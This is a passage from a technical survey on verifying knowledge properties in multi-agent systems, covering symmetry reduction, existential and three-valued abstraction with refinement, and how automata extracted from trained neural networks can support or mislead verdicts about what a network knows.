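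Computer security has the same problem, because a secret is safe only as long as an observer doesn't know it. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) explains why the standard temporal logic CTL\* can't express some requirements of this kind. A CTL\* formula can quantify over the runs from a given point, but a second quantifier replaces the run that the first one picked out, so the formula can't compare the two. The operator K does compare runs, since indistinguishable points can lie on different runs. *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, by Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, shows that even the µ-calculus, a very expressive logic of steps, can't in general define secrecy.

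One remedy is to add indistinguishability to the model. *Model Checking on Trees with Path Equivalences* (Alur, Černý and Chaudhuri) starts with the tree of a system's possible runs and adds "jump-edges" between nodes if an agent's observations on the way to them were identical. A related problem is that a more detailed version of a program may have extra variables that let an observer learn more than before. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (Baumann, Dam and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a notion of refinement that preserves ignorance.

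Guarantees for automatically constructed abstractions may therefore not extend to knowledge. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025), for example, concerns quotients that preserve all CTL\* formulas without "next". This is a strong guarantee about time, but the underlying relation has no clause for indistinguishable points, so the guarantee doesn't cover K.

### Symmetry reductions and false knowledge

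Many systems contain the same situation several times under different names. In the muddy children puzzle, each of n children may have mud on their forehead and sees only the others' foreheads. There are 2ⁿ possible starting states. If the children's names don't matter, these fall into n + 1 kinds, one for each number of muddy children. To check purely temporal properties, a model checker can often keep only one starting state of each kind.

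This fails for knowledge, because removing runs can create knowledge. *A symmetry reduction technique for model checking temporal-epistemic logic* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009) gives an example. Suppose we keep the state where nobody is muddy and the state where only child 2 is, but drop the state where only child 1 is. When nobody is muddy, child 1 sees only clean foreheads. The only remaining state that fits what she sees is the one where nobody is muddy, so she counts as knowing that she is clean. In the full system she doesn't know this.

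Cohen and colleagues repair the error with counterpart semantics, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. A claim about an individual in some other possible situation becomes a claim about that individual's counterpart there. In the reduced system, the counterparts come from permutations π of the agents' names:

> Kᵢφ holds at g exactly when, for every remaining reachable state g′ and every allowed permutation π with g ~ᵢ π⁻¹(g′), the renamed formula π(φ) holds at g′.

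In the example, let g be the state where nobody is muddy, let g′ be the state where only child 2 is, and let π swap the names 1 and 2. Undoing the swap turns g′ into the dropped state where only child 1 is muddy, which child 1 can't distinguish from g. The formula "child 1 is not muddy" becomes "child 2 is not muddy", which is false at g′. Child 1 therefore no longer wrongly counts as knowing that she is clean.

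Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these semantics, a formula is true of the full system exactly when it is true of the reduced one, as long as the permutations are symmetries of both the system and the formula. The requirement on the formula is always met when the formula applies the same condition to every agent.

In *A data symmetry reduction technique for temporal-epistemic logic*, Cohen, Dam and colleagues permute data instead of agents. Their example is a version of the bit transmission problem in which the receiver's bit has an arbitrary value before any message arrives. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves the system unchanged, but keeping only the four of the eight starting states in which the sender's bit is 1 would change what the receiver knows. In those four states, the two bits agree exactly when the receiver's bit is 1, so the receiver would know from the start whether its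 bit agrees with the sender's.

The repair is to treat two local states as indistinguishable if some permutation of the data turns one into the other. The receiver's states 0 and 1 then merge, and the receiver no longer knows whether the bits agree. The condition proved above for merging local states explains why this is safe. Swapping 0 and 1 turns any point where the receiver has a 0 into a bisimilar point where it has a 1, as long as the basic facts concern only whether the bits agree. If "the receiver's bit is 1" were a basic fact, the two points wouldn't be bisimilar.

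The savings were large in both papers. The table shows some of the biggest tests, including one on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which agents use secret random numbers to confirm each other's identity.

| System | States before | States after | Seconds before | Seconds after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 dining cryptographers | 737,280 | 98,304 | 302 | 9 |
| 16 muddy children | 65,536 at the start | 17 at the start | 2,082 | 37 |
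| Needham–Schroeder, 5 agents | 651,600 | 905 | 7,716 | 9 |

For the security protocol with N agents, the number of states fell by a factor of (N + 1)!, which is 720 for five agents. With six agents, the unreduced check hadn't finished after 24 hours, while the reduced one took 24 seconds. For the muddy children, memory use fell much less than time did, from 64 to 38 megabytes in the largest test.

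Bisimilar simplifications needn't come from a symmetry. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues, 2022) extends bisimulation to statements about what agents can bring about with limited information, and applies it to ThreeBallot, a voting system in which each voter fills in three ballots and takes home a copy of one. *(Bi)simulations for Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, 2017) reports how long it took to check whether an attacker can come to know how someone voted. With four voters and two candidates, a model that copied the ballots to a public board had about 226 billion states and took 823 seconds. A bisimilar model that only counted the votes had about 3 million states and took 2.4 seconds.

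### What a check on a trained network would need

All these systems came with a complete description of the agents and their environment. For a trained network, researchers have the weights, which determine how inputs change its state. But the condition for merging applies to points, which include the environment as well as the network's state.

First, the environment determines which points exist. *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (2012) emphasizes that indistinguishability must apply only to reachable states. If an analyst combined every state of the example network with every possible signal history, some combinations would put the network in N even though the last non-zero signal was +1. These points never occur, but including them would mean that the network no longer knows in N that p is false.

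It also determines what can happen next. Suppose the environment never sends −1 immediately after 0. The last signal before any point in B was 0, so the next signal can't be −1, and the network knows in B that p will still be true at the next step. It doesn't know this in A or C. Merging the three cells now loses this difference, even if p is the only basic fact. The weights haven't changed, and neither has the behavioural quotient if it allows for all inputs, so no test of the network alone would reveal the problem.

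If the environment has finitely many states and the network's cells are closed, partition refinement can check the condition. It first groups the reachable combinations of an environment state and a network cell by the basic facts instead of the outputs, then splits the groups by following only the steps that the environment allows. To preserve knowledge, it also splits a group if two members have different network cells and some group includes combinations with one of these cells but not the other. When no group splits any further, the combinations in each group are bisimilar, and two network cells can merge if they appear in exactly the same groups.

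This is feasible for artificial tasks, where researchers wrote the program that generates the inputs. It is much harder for a language model in ordinary use. For example, to decide whether merging two of the model's internal states would change what it knows about a patient's illness, an analyst would need to know which illnesses the patient could have, given each conversation, and how each conversation might continue. No one has such a complete model, so the analyst has to choose a limited set of situations and facts, or accept an abstraction that preserves only some formulas.

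## Abstraction with one-sided or three-valued verdicts

An abstraction that preserves only some formulas is still useful if the analyst knows which of its answers to trust. Under a one-sided abstraction, the answer "true" carries over to the original system, but "false" may not. A three-valued abstraction can also answer "undetermined", and its "true" and "false" answers both carry over.

*Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009) develops a one-sided method for interpreted systems called existential abstraction. The method divides each agent's local states into cells and its actions into groups. An abstract agent can go from cell C to cell D if at least one local state in C can go to at least one in D. A basic fact stays in the language only if it has the same truth value in all global states that the abstraction merges.

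Every run of the original system then has a counterpart in the abstract one, which usually has extra runs. The guarantee covers universal formulas, which negate only basic facts and refer to the future only in the form "on every path".

> If a universal formula is true in the abstract system, it is true in the original system.

The proof is by induction on the formula. For knowledge, suppose Kφ is true at the abstract version of a global state g. Take any reachable state s where the agent has the same local state as in g. The agent is then in the same cell in the abstract versions of both, and the abstract version of s is reachable because every concrete step has an abstract counterpart. So φ is true at the abstract version of s, and by the induction hypothesis it is true at s. Unlike the monotonicity result for positive formulas, this result allows the abstraction to have extra runs. These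 don't invalidate the proof because, like larger cells, they only make universal claims harder to satisfy.

### A card game

Cohen and colleagues' main example is a game for two players, A and B, with ten red and ten black cards. Each player gets nine cards and plays one in each round. Red beats black, and if both cards have the same colour, the higher number wins. A player's local state consists of the cards in their hand and a memory of all moves so far. A third agent keeps the score.

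Suppose B holds only red cards. Only one other red card exists, so B knows that B will win at least eight rounds and therefore the game. B also knows that A knows B will win, because A can work this out from their own hand. If A has nine black cards, B has at most one black card and wins at least eight rounds. If A has one red card and eight black ones, B has at least seven red cards, and at most one of them meets A's red card, so B wins at least six rounds.

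This reasoning uses only the colours. Cohen and colleagues therefore merge all red cards into one and all black cards into one, and drop the players' memories. When two cards of the same colour meet, the abstract scorekeeper may give the point to either player. The claim about what B and A know is still true in this simpler game, so it is true in the original.

They estimate that the original game has about 3 × 10¹⁸ reachable states and the abstract one about 5 million. But their definitions allow at most 55 × 55 × 55 = 166,375 abstract states, because a hand of at most nine cards has 55 possible combinations of colours and there are 55 possible scores.

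The abstraction also gives the wrong answer for the true formula that if B holds only red cards, B will eventually know that B *has* won. In the original game, B remembers the moves and can work out the score. In the abstract game, B's local state at the end is an empty hand, as it is after every game B loses, so B never knows the result.

Recording in B's cells how often B's red cards have met black ones is enough to repair this. The abstract B and the abstract scorekeeper both treat those rounds as wins for B, so if the number is five or more at the end, B has won in every abstract game that leads to the same cell. Adding B's score to the cells instead would not work, because the method abstracts each agent separately. When two red cards meet, the abstract B may count a win while the abstract scorekeeper gives the point to A. The two counts can then differ, and B's count no longer determines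 who won.

One abstract check can also cover infinitely many systems. Cohen and colleagues generalize the bit transmission problem to messages with any number of possible values. They pick one value and merge all the others, which gives the ordinary two-valued protocol. A single check of that protocol proves, for any number of values, that once the acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the value. Merging all the values into one would not work, because the language could no longer express "the value is d".

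### Spurious counterexamples

When the abstract system makes a universal formula false, either the formula really is false or the abstraction is too coarse. A standard way to find out is counterexample-guided refinement:

1. Check the formula on the abstract system, and stop if it is true.
2. If it is false, take the counterexample that the model checker returns and try to replay it in the original system.
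3. If the replay works, the formula is false in the original system too.
4. If the replay fails, the counterexample is spurious. Split a cell where the replay broke down, and start again.

The earlier cut of P at 0.93 shows how this works in the example network. After the signals −1, +1, the abstract system has a path on which the network stays in the low cell through two zeros. Replaying this path on the network fails at the second zero, because a 0 keeps the network in the low cell only if its state is below about 0.829, and after the first zero it is already at 0.911. If we split the low cell at 0.829, a 0 always leads from the lower part to the upper part and from the upper part to the high cell, which removes the spurious path.

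A counterexample to a knowledge claim needs more than one run. To show that the network doesn't know r (that the signal just received was +1) after +1, +1, the model checker must find a second run that ends in the same cell with r false, such as +1, 0. The network can produce both runs, but they end at different values, about 0.9999 and 0.963. If the exact value is the local state, the counterexample is spurious because it treats the two end states as indistinguishable.

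In *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies*, Koleini, Ritter and Ryan (2013) extended the refinement loop to such counterexamples, which branch like a tree. They say that Cohen and colleagues did not automate their approach or explain how to refine an abstraction after a spurious counterexample.

Their main application is a system for reviewing conference papers. Suppose a committee member, Alice, can see how many papers each member is assigned to review, and can list those papers except for any that she wrote. If the list has fewer papers than the count, she can infer that this member is reviewing her paper. The designers want authors never to know who reviews their papers. This requirement puts K under a negation, so it isn't a universal formula. Existential abstraction can make Alice seem ignorant by merging situations that she can tell apart, so a proof of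 secrecy in the abstract system wouldn't establish secrecy in the real one. Koleini and colleagues handle one class of such requirements with a separate, interactive refinement.

### May and must

Existential abstraction only overestimates what a system can do. A three-valued abstraction also includes an underestimate. There is a "may" step from cell C to cell D if some state in C leads to a state in D, and a "must" step if every state in C does. On the signal 0, the original low cell has may steps to itself and to the high cell but no must steps, because some of its states stay and others leave. A claim about every possible next step is true if it holds after all may steps, and false if it fails after some must step.

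A basic fact is true at an abstract state if it is true at all the concrete states merged there, false if it is false at all of them, and undetermined otherwise. "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are true, false if either is false, and undetermined otherwise.

In a closed partition, such as P, N and Z, the may and must steps coincide, so the network's next cell is certain. It can still be unclear what the network knows, because two states in the same cell may carry different information about the past.

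The three-valued clauses for knowledge use two sets of alternatives, one too large and one too small:

- Kφ is true if φ is true at every point that the agent may be unable to distinguish from the current one.
- Kφ is false if φ is false at some point that the agent certainly can't distinguish from the current one.
- Otherwise Kφ is undetermined.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "certainly", because two points in the same cell may have different exact local states. *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2015) therefore uses a very cautious rule, which makes Kφ false only if φ is false at the current state. An agent cannot know something false, so this verdict is correct whichever states the abstraction has merged.

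### From an undetermined verdict to a definite one

Suppose the example network's local state is its exact activation value, which the cells P, N and Z approximate. The environment's state records the last signal, which determines whether r is true. After the signals +1, +1, the abstract state is "P, last signal +1". The abstract state "P, last signal 0", where r is false, is also reachable and has the same cell, so Kr is not true. But r is true at the current state, so Kr is not false either.

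Now split P as in the earlier four-cell partition, so that the values that follow a 0 have a cell of their own. The second column gives the verdict on Kr with the original cells, and the third gives it after the split:

| Signals so far | P, N and Z | After the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1, +1 | undetermined | true |
| −1, +1 | undetermined | true |
| +1, 0 | false | false |
| −1 | false | false |

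The verdict "true" also holds for the exact values, so if the network's local state is its exact activation, the network knows r after +1, +1.

The cautious rule is seriously limited because it can never establish that an agent is ignorant of a true fact. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn illustrate this with a system that moves between a state where q is true and one where it is false, and an agent that has only one local state. The agent doesn't know q, but where q is true the verdict is "undetermined". Refining the abstraction can't change this, because it hasn't merged any states.

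Belardinelli and Lomuscio criticize the rule on these grounds in *A Three-value Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Epistemic Properties*. In their version, an abstract local state is a set of concrete ones, and the sets may overlap. A smaller set carries more information because it leaves fewer possibilities open. Two points are may-alternatives if the agent's information at both could be combined in some reachable state. One point is a must-alternative of another if the agent has at most as much information there. If every set contains only one state, both relations reduce to ordinary indistinguishability, and every verdict is the standard one.

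They apply this to a version of the muddy children puzzle in which a child may not see all the others. The father has announced that at least one child is muddy. Child 1 is muddy, sees that child 2 is clean and has no information about child 3. It is undetermined whether child 1 knows that she is muddy. She could be clean if child 3 is muddy, but she is not definitely clean in any state with the same or less information.

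If the cells don't overlap, both relations mean "in the same cell". In the example network, Kr would then be *false* after +1, +1, since r is false at another point in P. This verdict is wrong for the exact activation values. It doesn't contradict the preservation theorem of Belardinelli and Lomuscio, because the theorem also requires admissibility, which means that any two concrete global states in the same abstract state must be reachable from each other. The example fails this condition because the abstract state "P, last signal +1" includes the value 0.963 with a last signal of +1, a combination that never occurs.

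In effect, the condition requires that an agent's exact local state carry no more information about the environment than its cell does. Belardinelli and Lomuscio conjecture that it holds in most cases of interest. It seems likely to fail for neural networks, since activations usually contain much more of the input history than a small number of cells can record.

Earlier, in *Abstractions of Multi-Agent Systems*, Enea and Dima (2007) used Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic to prove several preservation results for the temporal logic of knowledge. According to Belardinelli and Lomuscio, the method has no separate over- and underestimates and so preserves only universal and existential formulas. Cohen and colleagues object that indistinguishability is given in its models rather than derived from local states. The method therefore doesn't produce a smaller multi-agent system that a model checker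 could read.

### Finding the cells automatically

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn also wanted an efficient procedure, so they chose a weak reading of statements about what groups of agents can bring about. With this reading, their algorithm checks a formula in time polynomial in the size of the model. If the result is undetermined, a refinement procedure splits the abstract states that caused this.

They tried the method on a sender that transmits 32 bits over an unreliable channel, a system with about 10¹⁹ states. An abstraction with four states was enough to show that the sender and the channel together can ensure that the receiver eventually knows a given bit. An initial two-state abstraction left it undetermined whether they can get the whole message delivered and acknowledged. The refined abstraction settled this but had only 2³² − 1 fewer states than the original system, about four billion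 out of 10¹⁹, so it saved almost nothing.

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn then extended the approach to systems with infinitely many states. In *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction against ATLK Specifications*, they describe MCMASPA, a tool that collects conditions such as "the counter is at most 0" from the agents' programs and the formula to be checked. Each consistent combination of these conditions and their negations becomes a cell, and an automatic solver computes which may steps exist.

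One test had two trains sharing tunnels, with unbounded counters recording which train has gone first more often. In another, a sender transmitted several whole numbers, and the tool confirmed that when the receiver has finished, it knows that the sender has too.

| System | Abstract states | Seconds to build the abstraction | Seconds to check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 tunnels | 1,152 | 13 | 0.23 |
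| 10 tunnels | 123,904 | 1,477 | 0.9 |
| 10 numbers | 4,032 | 57 | 0.21 |
| 20 numbers | 4,192,256 | 5,903 | 3.7 |

Nearly all the time went into building the abstraction. The tool could not determine whether a controller and a train can together make a counter reach 10, because it had put the values 1 to 9 into one cell and adding 1 leads out of that cell only from 9. The cell therefore has no must step, like the low cell of the example network.

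The next step was to choose better conditions after an undetermined verdict. In *Agent-Based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn first look for the smallest cause, which they call a failure pair: an abstract state and a part of the formula that is undetermined there, although all the smaller parts it depends on have definite values. They then split a cell with a Craig interpolant. If two statements contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only vocabulary the two share.

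For a knowledge formula, the two statements describe different concrete local states in the same cell, such as "h is 0.9999" and "h is 0.963" in the example network. One interpolant is "h is greater than 0.98". Splitting P at 0.98 shows that the network knows r after +1, +1. The verdict after −1, +1 is still undetermined because 0.766 and 0.911 both lie below the new boundary, so the procedure would need another interpolant to separate them.

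Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate the method with an auction in which each bidder has a fixed limit. At first, the method cannot determine whether the bidders have common knowledge that the auction will end. For a bidder with a limit of 10, the first interpolant is "the latest bid is at most 2", which doesn't settle the question. The procedure reaches a verdict after it has given every bid up to the limit its own state. Each refinement lies between the previous abstraction and the original system, but the original system may have infinitely many states, so the sequence of refinements may never end.

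Later work has concentrated on what agents can achieve. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, consider agents that observe only part of the system's state but remember everything they have observed. No algorithm can decide in general whether a group of such agents has a successful strategy. The framework approximates the system by one in which agents see the whole state, and refines the approximation if the verdict is undetermined. Any definite verdict it gives is correct, but it can't always reach one.

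*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) uses a richer language that can name strategies and assign them to agents. In the paper's test, a scheduler shares a processor among competing processes. With nine processes, the abstraction reduced 2,817 states to 12, and checking the abstract system took less than half a minute. Without abstraction, the check exceeded the three-hour limit even with four processes. The tool gave a definite answer for 83% of 10,000 random formulas, although an expert had chosen which states to merge.

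One-sided methods are still in use. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, remove variables from the description of a real-time system, so they never have to generate the full model. They test the method on a simplified version of the Estonian voting system. The guarantee covers universal formulas about time, but the language has no knowledge operator.

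### When nobody has specified the local state

These guarantees all compare an abstract system with a concrete one whose local states the designer has fixed. In the card game, the designer stipulates that players remember the moves, so the abstract verdict that B never knows the result is an error that refinement can correct. In the conference system, the access policy determines what each author can read. An undetermined verdict in such a system means that the analysis is incomplete, because the concrete system has an answer.

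A trained network comes with weights but no such specification. An analyst who proposes P, N and Z as its local states is not approximating anything. The proposal itself says which differences between activations count. So the same three cells can support different verdicts on the same question:

| Role of P, N and Z | Does the network know r after +1, +1? |
| --- | --- |
| They are the local states | no |
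| They approximate the exact activation value | undetermined at first, then yes after refinement |

If the raw activation vector is taken as the concrete local state, the preservation theorems hold, but refinement leads towards a state that contains almost the whole input history. In the example network, the exact activation value determines whether the number of +1 signals so far is odd, so no correct abstraction can give the verdict that the network doesn't know this. Splitting P into smaller intervals turns more of the undetermined verdicts into "yes", but no finite number of intervals settles every case, because successive values come arbitrarily close together after a long series of +1 signals. Refinement therefore has no natural stopping point before the exact values, where the verdict is nearly always "yes", whether or not the network uses the information.

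Stopping the refinement earlier because the cells look sensible doesn't solve the problem. In this literature, a good place to stop is where the formula gets a definite verdict. Under that criterion, whether the network "knows r" would depend on how long the analyst keeps refining, even though r makes no difference to any output.

The best reply is that the analyst can choose a concrete local state and justify it before the abstraction begins. It could be the behavioural quotient, the activations rounded to a stated precision, or the part of the state that a later component reads. The exact activation vector then becomes part of the environment, so the runs are still the network's own, but knowledge is ascribed to the agent only on the basis of the chosen part. All the guarantees hold again relative to this choice. The refinement loop has a definite target, and "undetermined" again means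 that the analysis is unfinished.

The verdict can still depend on the choice. If we round the example network's activation to two decimal places, the network always knows whether r is true. The rounded value is 1.00 after +1, +1 and 0.96 after +1, 0. With one decimal place, both histories give 1.0, so the network doesn't know r after +1, +1. The theorems apply to both versions, so the reason for preferring one has to come from elsewhere, for example from how small a difference the rest of the system can respond to.

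This reply makes the guarantees available in principle, but using them also requires a may relation that covers everything the network can do. Interval arithmetic provides one for the one-unit network. For a large network, someone has to bound where every state in a cell can go under every input, and building an automaton from sampled runs does not provide that bound.

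## What an inexact extracted model does to a knowledge verdict

An extracted model usually comes with a test score, which can measure different things. Task accuracy is how often the model gives the task's correct answer. Output fidelity is how often its output matches the network's. State fidelity is how often its current state matches the cell containing the network's activations. All three are averages over a sample. Proved equivalence is much stricter because it requires the model and the network to agree on every possible input.

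Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, notes that "fidelity" in the literature often means an extracted model's agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

Even perfect output fidelity leaves room for wrong knowledge verdicts. If an analyst cuts the example network's cell P at 0.93 and uses the first-visitor rule, the extracted automaton gets every output right but can stay in the low state after the network has moved to the high cell. It then wrongly implies that the network knows its last two non-zero signals were −1 and then +1. If the three signals are equally likely, the automaton and the network are in different cells at about 4.6% of moments in the long run. (The chance that the network was in N and then received a +1 and at least two zeros is 1/36. One zero is enough if the +1 came directly after a −1 received in P, which adds 1/54.)

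### What a sample can miss

A few errors can change a knowledge verdict even if they would hardly change an average, because K requires a fact to hold at every point in a cell. If φ is false at just one point in a cell, the network doesn't know φ anywhere in that cell, but an extracted model that omits the point gives the verdict "knows".

Suppose φ is false in 1 of every 1,000 runs that reach a certain cell. The chance that 1,000 independent samples of such runs contain no violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An analyst needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If only 5% of all runs reach the cell, the analyst would have to sample about 60,000 runs to get that many.

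High fidelity doesn't solve the problem, because the model's disagreements with the network may all fall in the cell the verdict depends on. Huang and colleagues counted a decompiled program as successful if it matched the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. The other 10% could fill a cell that holds 5% of the distribution. In general, if the model and the network disagree with probability ε and the cell has probability m, errors can make up as much as ε/m of the cell. Guaranteeing that errors make up at most 1% of a 5% cell requires at least 99.95% fidelity, and even that doesn't establish K.

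Simplifying a model by dropping rare transitions, as Cho and colleagues did with their agent traces, removes runs and can therefore lead us to ascribe knowledge that the system lacks.

### Learned automata can err in both directions

Existential abstraction is safe for universal formulas because it keeps every run of the original system. An automaton learned from queries or samples is not guaranteed to do this. It assigns one state to each input history, and when that state is wrong, the model includes a pair of history and state that never occurs and omits the actual pair.

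The digits network of Weiss and colleagues shows how an inexact model produces a false verdict of knowledge. The network made no errors in testing but accepts the invalid string "aca11". Suppose a monitor sees only whether the network accepts a string. If we model the network with the correct automaton for the language, which L\* proposed during the extraction, the monitor counts as knowing after every acceptance that the string is in the language. It never actually knows this, because the accepted string could be "aca11".

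Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, report errors in the other direction. They trained a network to recognize valid sequences of actions by a car's cruise controller, and it reached 99.91% accuracy on 16,000 test sequences. They wanted to check that it accepts a sequence only if each braking action follows an acceleration, with no other braking in between. Seven attempts to extract an automaton finished in time, and five of the seven automata violated this requirement. However, the network rejected every counterexample that the model checker found. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million sequences for each of the five automata, and the network accepted none that violated the requirement. An analyst who trusted these automata would conclude that a monitor who sees the network accept a sequence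 doesn't know that the requirement holds, but the tests don't support that conclusion.

### Proving that a network and an automaton agree

A proof of equivalence would remove these doubts, but no general method can provide one. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study recurrent language models, which assign a probability to each string. Their networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and compute with exact fractions. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two assign the same probabilities.

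The proof uses the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can answer it for all programs.

1. An older construction by Siegelmann turns any program and its input into a recurrent network. One unit of the network stays at 0 unless the program halts.
2. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this unit to the output. As long as it stays at 0, the network gives a string of n a's the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
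3. An automaton with a single state assigns exactly these probabilities. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent if and only if the program never halts.

So no algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata, since the distance would be zero exactly when the two are equivalent.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states and an exhaustive comparison is possible in principle. But 50 units with 32 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states, which is too many to check. Limiting the length of the strings also makes the problem decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is still EXP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially. They leave open the case of other activation functions, such as tanh.

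A general algorithm can, however, decide whether any string's probability differs between the two models by more than a chosen amount c, provided the network's probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm lists strings until they account for at least 1 − c of the probability in both models. No remaining string can differ by more than c, so it needs to check only the listed ones. This is little help with K, because a fact may be false only in runs that are each very improbable. The problem is also NP-hard when string length is limited, even for a network that stores each weight in two bits.

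A proof for a particular network is still possible. The table of intervals for the example network covers only single steps, but it proves that the three-state automaton is exact for strings of any length. For a ReLU network, the corresponding check is a problem that Wurm analyses, which is whether a rule of the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ" holds for every input to a network without recurrence. One step of a recurrent network is such a network, with the current state and the next signal as its input, so "from cell C, the signal 0 leads into cell D" is a rule of this kind if linear inequalities describe the cells.

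Wurm proves that checking these rules is co-NP-complete. Once we fix which units are active, a ReLU network is linear, so looking for a counterexample only requires solving linear inequalities, which is fast. But the number of combinations of active and inactive units grows exponentially with the number of units. Checking a proposed set of closed cells is therefore possible but hard in the worst case. The undecidability result implies that no method can, for every network, either find such cells or show that none exist.

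Wurm also considers rules that compare two inputs, and checks them by placing two copies of the network side by side. This suggests a direct test of knowledge for histories up to a fixed length. One could unroll two copies of the network over time and search for two histories that lead to the same state but differ in whether φ is true. If there are none, then at every moment up to that length the network knows whether φ is true.

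### What random testing promises

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, settle for an automaton that is probably approximately correct. The later paper by Mayr and colleagues sets out the guarantee. It starts with a probability distribution over strings. The automaton's error is the probability that it and the network classify a random string differently. If the algorithm stops because its automaton has passed the final test, then

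> the probability that the error is greater than ε is less than δ.

The algorithm is L\* with a random test in place of each equivalence query. In round i, it draws

(i ln 2 − ln δ) / ε

strings and accepts the automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the third round needs 6,685 strings. An automaton with an error greater than ε passes round i with probability less than δ/2ⁱ. Adding these chances over all rounds gives less than δ, so the guarantee holds however many rounds the algorithm needs.

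The guarantee covers only outputs, so it gives no direct information about internal states. It also applies only to the distribution used for sampling, and the network may receive quite different strings in use. The algorithm may also never find an automaton that passes its test, because some networks do not correspond to any finite automaton. Mayr and colleagues therefore limit the number of states. If the algorithm reaches the limit before passing the test, it returns an automaton that failed, with a weaker bound on the error. In an experiment with two types of brackets, they asked for an error of at most 0.00005, but the average bound they obtained was 0.16.

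Mayr and colleagues get better results by learning an automaton for the violations instead of the whole network. The program answers a membership query by checking whether the network accepts the string and the string breaks the requirement. If the learned automaton accepts any string, the network certainly violates the requirement, because at least one query must have found a real violation. If the automaton accepts nothing and has passed its test, the probability of drawing a violation is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

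On the cruise controller, this method found no violations and took less than a second. It also found errors in a network that modelled an online shop. That network scored 100% on its test set, but Mayr and colleagues had deliberately put faulty sequences in its training data. The method showed that the network accepted sequences in which a customer buys from an empty cart, and took under four seconds on average to find the first one. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) also combines learning with checking. Its method found errors faster than random sampling or checking an extracted automaton, and loops in its automata often revealed whole families of errors.

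The same method can test whether a network knows φ in cell C. The program would look for a history that leads to C and makes φ false. If it finds one, the network doesn't know φ in C. If it finds none, such histories are probably rare, but K requires that none exist.

### Transitions with guaranteed bounds

To support a verdict of "knows" without assumptions about probability, the model must include everything the network can do. Interval arithmetic can ensure this. For each cell and each signal, the analyst computes bounds on the network's next state and adds a transition to every cell that overlaps these bounds.

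With P cut at 0.93, the low cell runs from 0.76 to 0.93, and a signal of 0 maps it to values between 0.908 and 0.953. This range overlaps both cells, so the new model has transitions from low to low and from low to high. The first-visitor rule kept only the low-to-low transition. After the signals −1, +1, 0, 0, the new model allows the network to be in either cell. In the high cell, the last two non-zero signals need not have been −1 and then +1, so the model no longer implies that the network knows they were.

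Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, apply such bounds to agents with recurrent networks. In their small example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the state z starts at 0. At each step, the network computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z).

Since y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, the upper bound on z rises by 1 at each step. The method therefore proves that z is at most 2 after two steps, but for three steps it can only return "unknown". z actually stays at 0, because y₁ can't be greater than y₂ when both come from the same inputs, but interval bounds treat them as if they could vary independently. Here this only makes the result less informative. In a claim about knowledge, it could make the network seem not to know something it knows, but it couldn't make the network seem to know something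 it doesn't.

Hosseini and colleagues also use mixed-integer linear programming, an exact but slower method that represents each ReLU with a yes-or-no variable. This method proves the claim for three steps. They show that their verification problem is decidable for a fixed number of steps but undecidable in general without a limit. For some claims without a limit, they look for an inductive invariant, a set that contains all starting states and that no step leaves. The union of P, N and Z is an invariant of the example network. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) also uses invariants, to reduce questions about recurrent networks to questions about networks without recurrence.

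*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, comes closer to the framework used for knowledge. Its "neural interpreted systems" give each agent an explicit local state, made up of a private part and a percept that a neural network computes. In the paper's test, two aircraft try to avoid a collision. Each pilot's local state consists of the aircraft's climb rate and its latest advisory, which is one of nine possible advisories. The designer has therefore already chosen to include the advisory in the local state and leave out the network's activations.

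The scale was small. Each aircraft had nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units, and the researchers checked at most five one-second steps ahead. They tried three methods of checking from four starting positions. From two positions, no method finished a four- or five-step check within an hour. From the other two, the fastest method checked five steps in about ten seconds. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends the approach to any number of identical agents by reducing the problem to a bounded number of them.

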